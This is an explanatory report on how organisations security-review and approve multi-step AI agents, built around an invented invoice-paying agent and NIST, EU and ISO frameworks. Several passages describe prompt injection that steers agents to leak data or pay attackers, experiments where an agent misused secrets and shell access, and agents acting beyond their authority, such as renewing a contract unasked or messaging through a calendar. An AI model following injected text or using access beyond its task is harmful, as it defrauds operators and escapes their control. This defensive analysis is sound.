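# Security review and approval of AI agents that take multi-step actions

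## What a security review does and what an AI agent changes

In a security review, an organisation examines a piece of software before letting it run on its systems and handle its data. The review leads up to a system authorization, the formal decision by a responsible person that the system may operate. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. A tool is any function or outside service the agent can call, such as email, a database, a shell (a computer's command line) or a payment system.

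In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public how to secure such software. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, replied that the term "agent" has no settled definition yet and used much the same definition as the one above. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement among the replies that the basic principles of computer security still apply to agents but need adapting.

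### How an organisation ordinarily approves software

Security reviews differ in name and thoroughness between organisations, but their parts are much the same: a description of the system, a threat model, a checklist of safeguards, tests, a signed approval, and a date for the next review. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out a full official version in seven steps (prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, monitor). US federal agencies must follow it, and other organisations can use it voluntarily.

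A security review starts with a description of the system. The description sets the authorization boundary, which contains the people, processes and technology that the decision will cover. The organisation records the components, data flows, responsible people and safeguards inside that boundary, according to NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, a June 2026 notice about new guidance on these descriptions. Licata, McWhite and colleagues, who wrote the guidance, also ask for the expected behaviour of all the people who manage, support or use the system.

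A threat model is an account of what could go wrong with the system, who might cause it and what would stop them. Teams usually produce one through discussion. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends a meeting of at least two hours with engineers, testers, security analysts and the product's owners. The first hour is for agreeing on how the system is built, and the second is for discussing threats and remedies. If two hours isn't enough, it advises splitting the system into smaller parts and modeling each separately.

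The checklist consists of controls, the security term for safeguards such as a login requirement, an encrypted disk or a backup. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) catalogues controls for dangers including hostile attacks, human errors and natural disasters. An organisation picks the controls that suit the system, puts them in place and has an assessor check that they work.

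The *AppSec Review Template Process* in the handbook of GitLab, a software company, describes how a reviewer handles testing. The reviewer turns the request into a prioritised list of testable items, with anything that touches logins or access rights near the top, then works down the list and notes how much of each item the tests covered. The reviewer gives every finding a severity, from informational to critical, and includes steps to reproduce it where possible. In the conclusion, the reviewer lists what they could not examine.

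Some risk always remains, and a named person has to accept it. NIST calls this person the authorizing official, who may not delegate the acceptance. At CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer has this role. This officer receives at least seven documents, including the security and privacy plan, the assessors' report, a list of unfixed problems with target dates, and a plan for keeping essential functions going after a breakdown.

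An approval at CMS usually lasts three years. During that time the system's owner arranges control assessments, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and a recertification every year. A major change, such as a software upgrade, a new kind of data or a breach, reopens the approval early. NIST lets an organisation drop the expiry date if its monitoring is good enough to keep the approving official informed.

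### An invented example: the invoice agent

In this fictitious example, a company uses an AI agent in its accounts department. The agent reads suppliers' emails, checks purchase orders, edits supplier records and pays invoices of up to $5,000 each. It handles 400 invoices a day, or 8,000 in a month of 20 working days.

### How an agent works

Between the model and everything else sits the harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment. The harness runs a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the invoice agent would go round in the same way:

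1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the goal, say, to deal with the invoice that has just arrived.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces text. Some of it may be a plan: open the email, find the matching purchase order, compare the amounts, pay.
3. The text ends either in a final answer or in a request to call a tool, such as a search for the purchase order. The model itself touches nothing. The harness makes the call.
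4. The harness adds the result, here the purchase order, to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which may keep to the plan or change it in the light of the result. The loop goes on until the model produces a message instead of a tool call.

According to Bolin, a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model receives only each tool's name, a short description and the parameters it takes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

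OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) stresses that an agent's isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. A harness therefore does not guarantee isolation. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that outlasts the task. According to Anthropic, these notes typically include a user's preferences, summaries of documents, and approaches that worked before. The agent writes the notes itself as it works, and it can save a mistaken inference as easily as a fact. Some agents also start sub-agents, which each take on part of the job. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI search company Perplexity's reply to NIST, that sub-agents often work with only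 part of the context and pass results through shared files or memory.

To act in another system, an agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves its identity to that system. The long-standing principle of least privilege is to give a user or program only the access its task requires. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), five governments' cyber agencies apply this principle to agents and advise organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access.

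Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, formalizes least privilege by defining an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the execution environment and P the privileges. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum for the task and the agent exercises the excess through calls to the tools in T. The risk is greater when untrusted text influences those calls. Often nobody chose to grant the excess privileges. A program on a server can commonly read any credentials in that server's environment, and so can an agent with a shell tool.

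Goel tested this with a simple agent built on GPT-5.1 with five tools, running each scenario ten times without defences. The agent used the shell in four of ten runs of a task that required only reading and writing files. It accessed the secrets in all ten runs of the scenario that placed them in the environment. These results show that an agent can use access it doesn't need. They don't show how often deployed agents misbehave, because the scenarios were designed to elicit the problem, each was run only ten times, and the model is no longer current.

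### What ordinary review takes for granted

An ordinary review relies on five assumptions: that developers fix the software's behaviour in advance, that somebody can list its functions, that its inputs are data and not instructions, that an identity implies a purpose, and that the version now running is the version that passed. These were never strictly true, since programs update themselves, web pages carry code, and employees misuse their accounts, but they held well enough for most software. An agent can make all five less reliable at once.

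Conventional programs mostly follow a workflow that their developers wrote. Li and colleagues observe that an agent builds its workflow as it runs, from a general goal and the result of the last tool call. It may also act differently on two runs with the same input. This makes it harder for a tester to document a flaw by listing the steps that reproduce it, since those steps may not trigger the flaw every time.

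OpenAI illustrates the difference with an invoice workflow. Partway through the work, a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. An employee would recognise that renewing it is a new commitment and ask a superior. Conventional software would stop because no rule covers the case. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task, and pay. The payment system may permit both the supplier and the amount, but nobody authorised the company to enter into the contract. This kind of failure needs no attacker, so Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, another reply to NIST, treats unreliable behaviour as a security vulnerability in its own right.

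A reviewer can usually list an agent's tools, but not everything the agent can do with them. A single shell tool lets the agent run any command the machine will accept, and tools that are harmless individually can do harm in sequence. Goel gives the example of an agent that reads a file, processes it and writes the output, which may let whoever controls the first file decide what gets written elsewhere. Anthropic describes a hypothetical agent with no access to email that finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent had permission to edit the calendar, and a reviewer checking the list of tools would have had little reason to note that this one could send messages.

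Much of computer security means keeping data separate from code. If somebody types a database command into the surname field of a well-made web form, the form stores the command as text and doesn't run it. Agents lack this separation because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same prompt. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text in that material steers the agent into actions its user did not ask for. Li and colleagues describe a web page with hidden text that directs a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the entries to an attacker's server. In Goel's experiment, which used no defences, the agent followed instructions planted in the files it was working on in nine runs out of ten.

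Memory makes injected text harder to catch. If an agent saves the text as a note, it can influence an action weeks later, long after any scan of the original document. By then, according to Anthropic, the agent appears to be reasoning normally from context it already trusts.

A credential establishes who is calling. With human users, an organisation can usually infer what the caller is supposed to do and whether they are likely to keep to it, because an accounts clerk, for example, has a job description, a manager and something to lose. Li and colleagues note that desktop computing gives people broad access on roughly these grounds, because most users act in good faith, audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and people work slowly. An agent holding the clerk's credential has the same access, but it works at machine speed and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.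 OpenAI's guide says that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised there.

When sub-agents are involved, a valid request is even weaker evidence that a person authorised the action. An agent with few privileges can get a more privileged agent to perform an operation that the first agent could not. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem. The receiving system gets a valid request from an identity it recognises, and the organisation may later find no clear chain of authorisation leading back to a person.

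Reviewers know that software changes, which is why CMS reopens approvals and NIST's framework includes a monitoring step. But they assume that somebody can notice and report each change, and an agent can change without anyone noticing. Bolin notes that an outside server that supplies tools can alter its list of them in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI warns that a connector with read-only access today may gain write access after an update. Anthropic adds that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what the tool does after the customer has approved it, and the agent cannot tell. This is much less likely with a tool that is installed locally and pinned to one version.

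The agent's own notes also change, so it may act in December on something it saved in June, even with the same model, tools and permissions. NIST wrote in 2018 that changes by external providers can be hard to detect, and for many agents an external provider now supplies the model itself.

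## Where existing review frameworks fall short

An organisation that wants to approve an AI agent can usually draw on existing material, such as a government catalogue of controls, a certificate for how it manages AI, the requirements of European law and security reports from its vendors. Each is of some use in reviewing an agent, but each leaves out something that a reviewer of the invoice agent would need to know.

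### Which instruments are binding

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. The table also covers US federal system authorization and the reports companies collect from vendors.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 with federal system authorization | Binding on US federal agencies, voluntary for others | One system inside its authorization boundary | A signed decision that the system may operate |
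| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | How an organisation manages AI risk over a system's life | The organisation's own records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The organisation's management system for AI | A certificate, typically valid for three years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding in the EU for certain products and listed uses | The AI system and the companies that supply and use it | A conformity assessment and technical documentation |
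| SOC 2 reports and vendor questionnaires | Voluntary in law, though customers often insist on them | The vendor's safeguards | An accountant's report and the vendor's answers |

Surveys of the field often misstate which rules are binding and what they cover. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states that the generative AI profile "mandates" continuous asset discovery and automated attack testing, but the profile's suggestions are voluntary. The survey also classes agents that execute financial transactions as high-risk AI systems. The EU AI Act's high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, but does not include paying invoices.

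Voluntary guidance can still have legal and commercial effects. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and insurers and government buyers to adopt it too. Colorado's original AI law recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, according to Dhiman, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

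ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary and does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act. It shows that an organisation runs a conforming management system, but a particular high-risk system may still fail the Act's requirements. The Act provides for harmonised standards that will create a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has adopted them. Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat the certificate as evidence of compliance before then.

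### What each instrument leaves out

Much of an ordinary review under SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, also applies to agents. For instance, a reviewer checking the control on separation of duties would notice that the invoice agent both edits supplier records and pays suppliers. Accounts departments have long divided those jobs between clerks, because one person doing both could redirect a payment and hide it.

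The catalogue also has a control for preventing injection attacks, but the remedies it suggests depend on keeping data separate from code, and an agent's prompt doesn't separate them. A reviewer could mark the invoice database as meeting this control without asking what the agent will do when a supplier's email contains an instruction to change the bank details.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, is specific to AI and has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe the context and who could be affected), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). The generative AI profile of July 2024 adds twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions. The accounts department could use mapping to identify who loses money if a payment goes to the wrong place, and the profile describes prompt injection. But according to *AGENTSAFE*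 (2025), the framework has no operational metrics for safe tool use or for resistance to prompt injection. The department could complete all four functions without setting a pass threshold, such as the maximum number of planted instructions in a thousand that the agent may follow.

The NIST framework and the EU AI Act both define AI systems in terms that cover agents, but the NIST framework has no separate definition of agentic AI and little guidance specific to it. *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes the NIST framework's statement that AI systems "operate with varying levels of autonomy", and the EU Act's definition uses almost the same words. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) therefore overstates the gap when it claims that these two documents and ISO/IEC 42001 contain no references to agents or autonomous AI systems.

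ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. It has 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies certify organisations against the standard and audit them annually afterwards. A certified company should be able to name the person responsible for its invoice agent and show how it corrects failures. The standard requires an impact assessment where a system could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. If the invoice agent makes a mistake, the company itself bears most of the loss, so the accounts department might reasonably skip that assessment, although it would still have to do a general risk assessment. The certification audit concerns the company's procedures, and an auditor could complete it without checking whether the agent can send $5,000 to an account it added to the records a minute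 earlier.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties are the most demanding of the five. A provider must manage risks, govern its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Operators must also be able to "monitor, understand, and, where necessary, interrupt" the system, as quoted in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). These duties would suit an agent well, but they apply by intended purpose, and the invoice agent's purpose is not listed. This part of the Act therefore gives its reviewer no questions to answer, even though the agent may pay out up to $2 million a day (400 invoices of $5,000). Dhiman points out that a system can be high-risk in law but have a modest measured risk, or the reverse, as with the invoice agent.

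Classifying software by purpose also works less well when the software chooses its own steps. If the agent began to judge whether a sole trader was creditworthy before paying in advance, that could be a listed use that nobody had declared.

If the company buys the agent from a vendor, its reviewer will probably ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's safeguards. The report always covers security and may also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type 2" report examines whether the safeguards worked over a past period, often six or twelve months. The reviewer may also send a questionnaire about encryption, staff access and breach notification. This evidence is as useful for an agent vendor as for any other cloud service, since the vendor may hold the supplier records. But the invoice agent acts in the customer's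 systems with the customer's credentials, which the report largely doesn't cover. The reviewer also can't use a report on past safeguards to check whether the agent still runs on the same model as it did during the audit.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) describes the ISO standards and NIST frameworks as intentionally high-level. They set out what an organisation should govern and monitor, but not where to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence to keep for replaying a disputed action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) finds the same gap at runtime and proposes supplementing the existing frameworks there.

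*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) says that an assessment of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be partial, and that the auditor must add an agent-specific source. It suggests the AIUC-1 standard, the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile, or the lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

### What the replies to NIST agreed on

In a January 2026 request for information, NIST asked whether some existing cybersecurity practices might be inappropriate for agents, and how to assess the security of a particular agent. It limited the inquiry to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and to risks that come from the model rather than from ordinary software bugs. One of those risks is that a model pursues the wrong objective even though nobody has tampered with it.

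Riggs and colleagues summarised more than 80 substantive comments, received in March, in a report for NIST (AI 800-5). Commenters widely agreed that known principles need adapting, that agents present novel security threats, and that security worries are holding back adoption. They wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

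Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed the filings. They found that the most common request was for agent-specific additions to the existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, were among those asking for this. The filers also largely agreed that prompt injection is the main threat and that a model's own refusals should not count as a control. Two filers cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

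The filers differed over how specific the guidance should be. Trade associations such as USTelecom and CTIA wanted it to be voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that every agent needs at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same ruling on the same request. These positions are compatible, since voluntary guidance could recommend such a layer. But Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a standard built around one architecture favours the companies whose products already match it, and they see this risk most clearly in the competing proposals for agent identity. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only filer to raise the effect on small firms directly, warning against guidance written as if every firm had the resources of the largest companies.

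### Control overlays and the COSAiS project

NIST can already make the additions that most filers wanted by using a control overlay. The controls in SP 800-53 are general because the catalogue has to serve every kind of information system. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by adding controls, dropping those that don't apply and filling in details that the catalogue leaves open. An overlay for agents could, for instance, apply the rule of least privilege by requiring an agent's credential to expire when its task ends.

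In August 2025 NIST published a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST promised "implementation-focused guidelines" that build on existing resources in its announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. The paper proposed five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and the work of AI developers. DHInsights gives coding assistants and office copilots as examples of single agents, and the invoice agent would be another.

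NIST has not yet published either agent overlay. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offers an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026 to rename the project COSIS, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The updated page still listed both agent overlays as "proposed use cases". A reviewer who wants to approve an agent under SP 800-53 today must therefore tailor the controls alone.

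The finished overlays may not cover every failure either. Their stated focus is the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An attacker who gets the invoice agent to alter a supplier's bank details falls within that focus, because the change damages the integrity of a record. An agent that renews a lapsing subscription without anyone's authority may fall outside it, because the agent has leaked no data, corrupted no records and taken nothing offline. NIST's request for information treated misdirected objectives as a security risk, but only where they threaten the same three properties.

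### Adapting the known principles or starting again

People disagree about how much of an ordinary review still works once it includes controls for agents. Few of them want to discard the existing frameworks.

The argument for adapting existing review frameworks is that many of the remedies are old. The company could set its payment system to reject any payment without a purchase order, and require a second person to confirm new bank details by telephone. Accountants used both rules before they had computers, and both apply regardless of the model's output. The trade association TechNet (2026) recommends combining such deterministic controls with newer defences that can reason about what an agent is doing.

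OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, which suggests that existing frameworks have something to offer. But a match between a vulnerability and a control doesn't mean the control is enough. The injection control in SP 800-53 would match prompt injection by name, but its usual remedy doesn't work against prompt injection. Dhiman similarly finds crosswalks useful but prone to obscure real differences between the instruments they compare.

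Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that agents bring a new class of security concern. They say most frameworks assume that a program follows a fixed path, keeps no state between runs, has clear trust boundaries and receives identifiable hostile inputs. None of these assumptions holds when several agents share memory and delegate work to one another. They compiled a list of 193 threats and scored 16 frameworks against it on a three-point scale. The frameworks did worst on non-determinism, with a mean score of 1.231. The best framework, OWASP's, scored 65.3% overall.

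The argument about assumptions is stronger than the numbers. Nguyen and colleagues used an AI model to generate about 1,700 candidate threats, and their prompts required it to explain how each one differed from risks that NIST's publications already address. Any framework that concentrates on familiar threats will score low against such a list, however well it handles them. The 65.3% figure is also hard to interpret. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the mean scores suggest, it is equivalent to about 1.96 out of 3, and a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%.

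According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. US law defines an incident largely by a lack of lawful authority or a breach of policy, but an agent with valid credentials can do damage without clearly lacking authority or breaching policy.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has since defined a new category called the "control incident". In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The unauthorised subscription could count as a control incident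 if the sum were significant, but a payment diverted by a planted email would not, because an attacker directed it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its practices are tied throughout to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, so the agencies needed a new concept but could keep most of the old procedures.

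Many commenters say that agents pose unique threats and also want guidance to be voluntary and non-prescriptive. For example, Cybersecurity Dive reports that BSA, a software trade association, listed four threats unique to agents, including that they switch between tools, which makes "static policy enforcement" difficult. BSA is also one of the associations that asked for such guidance.

NIST SP 800-53 distinguishes a control's functionality, which is the strength of the safeguard, from its assurance, which is the measure of confidence that it works. Those who favour adapting existing frameworks have the better case on functionality, because least privilege, separation of duties and isolation restrict an agent much as they restrict a clerk or a conventional program. But adding controls does not by itself give a reviewer the confidence that comes from testing software with fixed functions,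 so the critics have the better case on assurance.

### The shortage of ways to verify compliance

Even where a framework states the right requirement, both sides lack an agreed way to check that an agent meets it. *Mind The Gap* notes that NIST's AI framework relies heavily on "test, evaluation, verification, and validation". Many of those tests are not yet standardised for agents.

The Computing Research Association's *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) calls debugging an agent "incredibly difficult". The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, describes the field as nascent and agents as hard to evaluate for vulnerabilities in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). Several other respondents told NIST that standards for logging agents' actions are underdeveloped, so an auditor may lack a reliable record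 to examine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* finds no security certification requirement for the outside servers that supply agents' tools, despite documented critical vulnerabilities.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. A risk management framework for agents ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness. The experts think both still need to be developed. Some of the paper's authors have an interest in the result, since three work for Irregular, which sells security audits and attack tests, and another co-founded a firm that builds tools for monitoring agents. They disclose this, and the research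 institute RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. Enough unrelated sources make the same complaint that it does not depend on this paper.

*Policy Cards* (2025) observes that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act define what information must exist, but not how to record it in a form that software can check. It proposes a machine-readable format for an agent's rules and the evidence behind them. With this format, an auditor could quickly confirm that the accounts department has set a $5,000 limit for its agent and named the supporting evidence. The auditor would still need to test whether the agent keeps to the limit.

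Testing for rare failures takes many runs. Researchers at Princeton University proposed standard methods for evaluating reliability and, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. At 99.9%, the invoice agent would mishandle about eight of its 8,000 invoices a month, and at 99.999% about one a year. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs roughly 3,000 independent runs with no failures. For one in 100,000, the tester needs roughly 300,000, more than three years' worth of invoices. The test cases would also have to resemble what the agent will meet in use, including emails from attackers who change their methods, and the tester would have to start the count again for each new model.

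Limits enforced outside the model are much easier to verify. If the payment system is supposed to reject payments to bank accounts less than a week old, a tester can check the rule with a few attempts, and the result does not depend on which model the agent uses. This is a practical reason for the enforcement layer that Perplexity and others recommended to NIST, although such a layer restricts only the actions that somebody thought to include.

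## Why reviews fall behind deployment

An organisation with good tests and enforced limits can still finish its review too late. Standards and laws take years to write, a review commonly takes months, and an agent can change within weeks. A reviewer may therefore have to work without settled guidance and then approve a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

### Standards and laws

The main public steps since August 2025 were these:

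- 14 August 2025: NIST (2025) released the concept paper for its AI control overlays. It planned to publish a draft of the first overlay in fiscal year 2026, according to Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*.
- 8 January 2026: NIST published its request for information on agents and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI.
- February 2026: NIST started a programme of standards work on agents, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The news site ExecutiveGov listed its priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.
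- May 2026: Victoria Pillitteri, a NIST manager, expected a draft agent overlay between late summer and early fall and final guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).
- 27 July 2026: an amendment to the EU AI Act came into force. As The National Law Review reported that month, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.
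- October 2026: NIST, NSA and CISA issued their ten voluntary practices for incidents. NIST also published Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on how agents prove who they are.
- 9 November 2026: NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and their remedies, with comments open until 18 December.

Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September, and three weeks later NIST's project page still listed no public draft of any overlay. Some of the delay comes from asking for comments, which also improves the guidance. Pillitteri said that NIST's standards can't keep pace with a technology like AI. Because organisations are already adopting AI, she said, her team would issue the overlays in draft one after another.

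The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties gives companies more time to prepare, but they can deploy agents in the meantime. A company that starts using an agent to screen job applicants today can run it for about a year before those duties apply.

### How long a review takes

There is no agreed figure for how long the US government takes to approve a system. In *Outpaced*, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government records for baseline figures and found none for the whole process or any single stage. People also start counting at different points. Programme managers count from contract award, approving officials from the arrival of a complete file, and contractors from the day they receive clear requirements.

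Tony Brannum, a technology official at the US Department of Agriculture, said the federal average was 210 days, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. He said his own department had sometimes needed only two months. Given what Carroll found, the average is best treated as one official's estimate. Carroll also reports a cybersecurity firm's internal survey, in which 20 projects took up to 36 months. More than half of them lost time waiting for credentials or portal access.

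FedRAMP is the US programme that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can use it. At the start of its 2025 fiscal year, final authorization took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). A new service that managed to find a sponsoring agency could expect the whole process to take two to three years. By September 2025 the programme had cut its final review to under 30 days, but that review is only the last stage of the process.

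Lazarus Alliance's *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* measures an earlier stage, from kickoff to draft report. This commercial assessor completed 12 cloud assessments, and the median time for that stage was 42 business days. It had to ask for more evidence in 11 of the 12.

Much of the time a review takes is spent waiting. Carroll describes a hypothetical military project in which the assessment takes about a month and the file then sits in the approving official's queue for months. Such an official may have only a handful of staff and be responsible for hundreds of systems. The file can also go out of date while it waits, because it describes the system as it was on the day of submission.

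The federal figures probably overstate the wait at a company approving its own invoice agent, because the company doesn't have to search for an official with the right legal powers. But a company with one security team and many requests will also have a queue.

### How fast the agents change

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, finds that agents' abilities have grown rapidly since late 2024, above all in software engineering. It attributes this growth to training that rewards a model for results a program can check, and to more sophisticated harnesses. A newly trained model or a new harness can change what an approved agent does, even if its owner doesn't change its tools or permissions. On a stronger model, the invoice agent might start to settle disputes that it used to pass to a clerk, and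 the tests from its first review wouldn't cover that.

The owner doesn't always choose when an agent changes, because a vendor can update a hosted model or give a connector new powers. Government policy now makes such changes easier for cloud vendors. Under FedRAMP's older rules, a provider had to request approval for a significant change, and a software trade association complained in 2023 that this took four to twelve months. FedRAMP has begun to let providers send a notice instead. Customers get fixes sooner, but an agency gives up its veto and may learn from a notice that a service it approved has changed.

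Gekker and colleagues write that the gap between AI adoption and security readiness keeps widening, though this is informed opinion, not a measurement.

### What the mismatch does to a review

Suppose a review takes 12 weeks, and every four weeks the agent undergoes a material change, meaning one that could alter its impact. If the review begins with version 1, version 2 goes live at the end of week 4, version 3 at the end of week 8, and version 4 at the end of week 12, just as the official signs the approval for version 1.

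A review that takes R weeks ends R/C versions behind, rounded down, if changes come every C weeks. At Brannum's average of 210 days, or 30 weeks, it would end seven versions behind. Restarting the review after each change wouldn't help, because a 12-week review would then never finish.

A company could ensure that it approves the same version of the agent it runs by freezing its model, tools and instructions during a 12-week review. But if updates arrive every four weeks, as assumed here, three would be waiting by the end, and some might fix security flaws. The company also can't freeze a component that a vendor updates on its own schedule.

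The number of reviewers also limits how many changes a company can review. A company with 200 agents, one material change per agent each month and six hours of review per change has 200 × 1 × 6 = 1,200 hours of review work a month. If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the company needs eight full-time reviewers, not counting reviews of new agents. Five reviewers could handle only 125 changes a month, leaving 75 agents running with unreviewed changes. The work may also come all at once, since one model update can alter all 200 agents on the same day.

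FedRAMP had a similar backlog at the start of its 2025 fiscal year, with nearly 90 cloud services waiting. It had planned to complete 50 authorizations but completed 131 after moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and putting most other work aside. FedRAMP still named hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk, with nearly ten full-time posts open during a federal hiring freeze.

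These delays also complicate any survey of how many agents have passed a review. In the 12-week example, a company could truthfully answer that it had reviewed every agent, although none was running the version that passed. Nextgov/FCW's *Navigating agentic AI security challenges in the federal boundary* draws on responses from 150 senior US federal and defence leaders. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and identities, sponsored it. According to the published summary, the responses "indicate a need for security and governance". That finding favours Okta's business, and the summary doesn't give the share of agents that had been reviewed. A company can get a better number from its own records by dividing the number of agents whose current version has passed by the total number it runs.

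### Faster ways to review, and what they give up

Under continuous authorization, an official approves the process that builds and checks new versions, and any version that passes the checks may run without separate approval. Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, began working this way in 2018. According to Carroll, the US military's 2024 criteria require continuous monitoring of controls, active defence against attacks, and development practices that build security into every release. Continuous authorization speeds up updates but not the first approval.

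The accounts department could test each new version of its agent on a fixed set of invoices, some containing planted instructions, instead of having a person review the version before it pays anyone. A failure that the tests didn't cover would then first appear in real payments, and monitoring would have to catch it. Carroll finds that federal systems rarely achieve continuous monitoring, even though it became a formal requirement in 2014. Changes that bypass the testing process, such as a vendor's update to a hosted model, would also go unchecked.

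FedRAMP 20x, a newer route to authorization, shortens the paperwork by replacing much of the written file with machine-readable records that software can validate. FedRAMP received 27 submissions and granted 13 authorizations in the 20x pilot between May and September 2025. It then planned to retire the older route for most services by the middle of fiscal year 2027. The programme's consolidated rules date from 24 June 2026 and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to *FedRAMP ATO in 2026*, a page by the consultancy Elevate Consult.

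Software can check every hour that the invoice agent's payment limit is still $5,000, but it can't decide whether the agent should be paying suppliers at all. A reviewer who keeps seeing the checks pass may stop asking that question. Carroll, who wants AI systems to attack and test government software continuously, acknowledges that staff may come to trust such tools too readily. Carroll counters in the same study that many human assessors already work from checklists without understanding the technology. This criticism of the checklists is fair, but it doesn't show that automated checks would catch what the assessors miss.

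A pre-approved pattern is a standard design, including the harness, logging, credentials and limits, that reviewers examine once and many agents then use. The US military does something similar with platforms, computing environments it has already assessed. Carroll reports that an application designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80% of the controls it requires. If a model update needed 60 hours of shared testing and then one hour per agent, the company with 200 agents would need 260 hours instead of 1,200.

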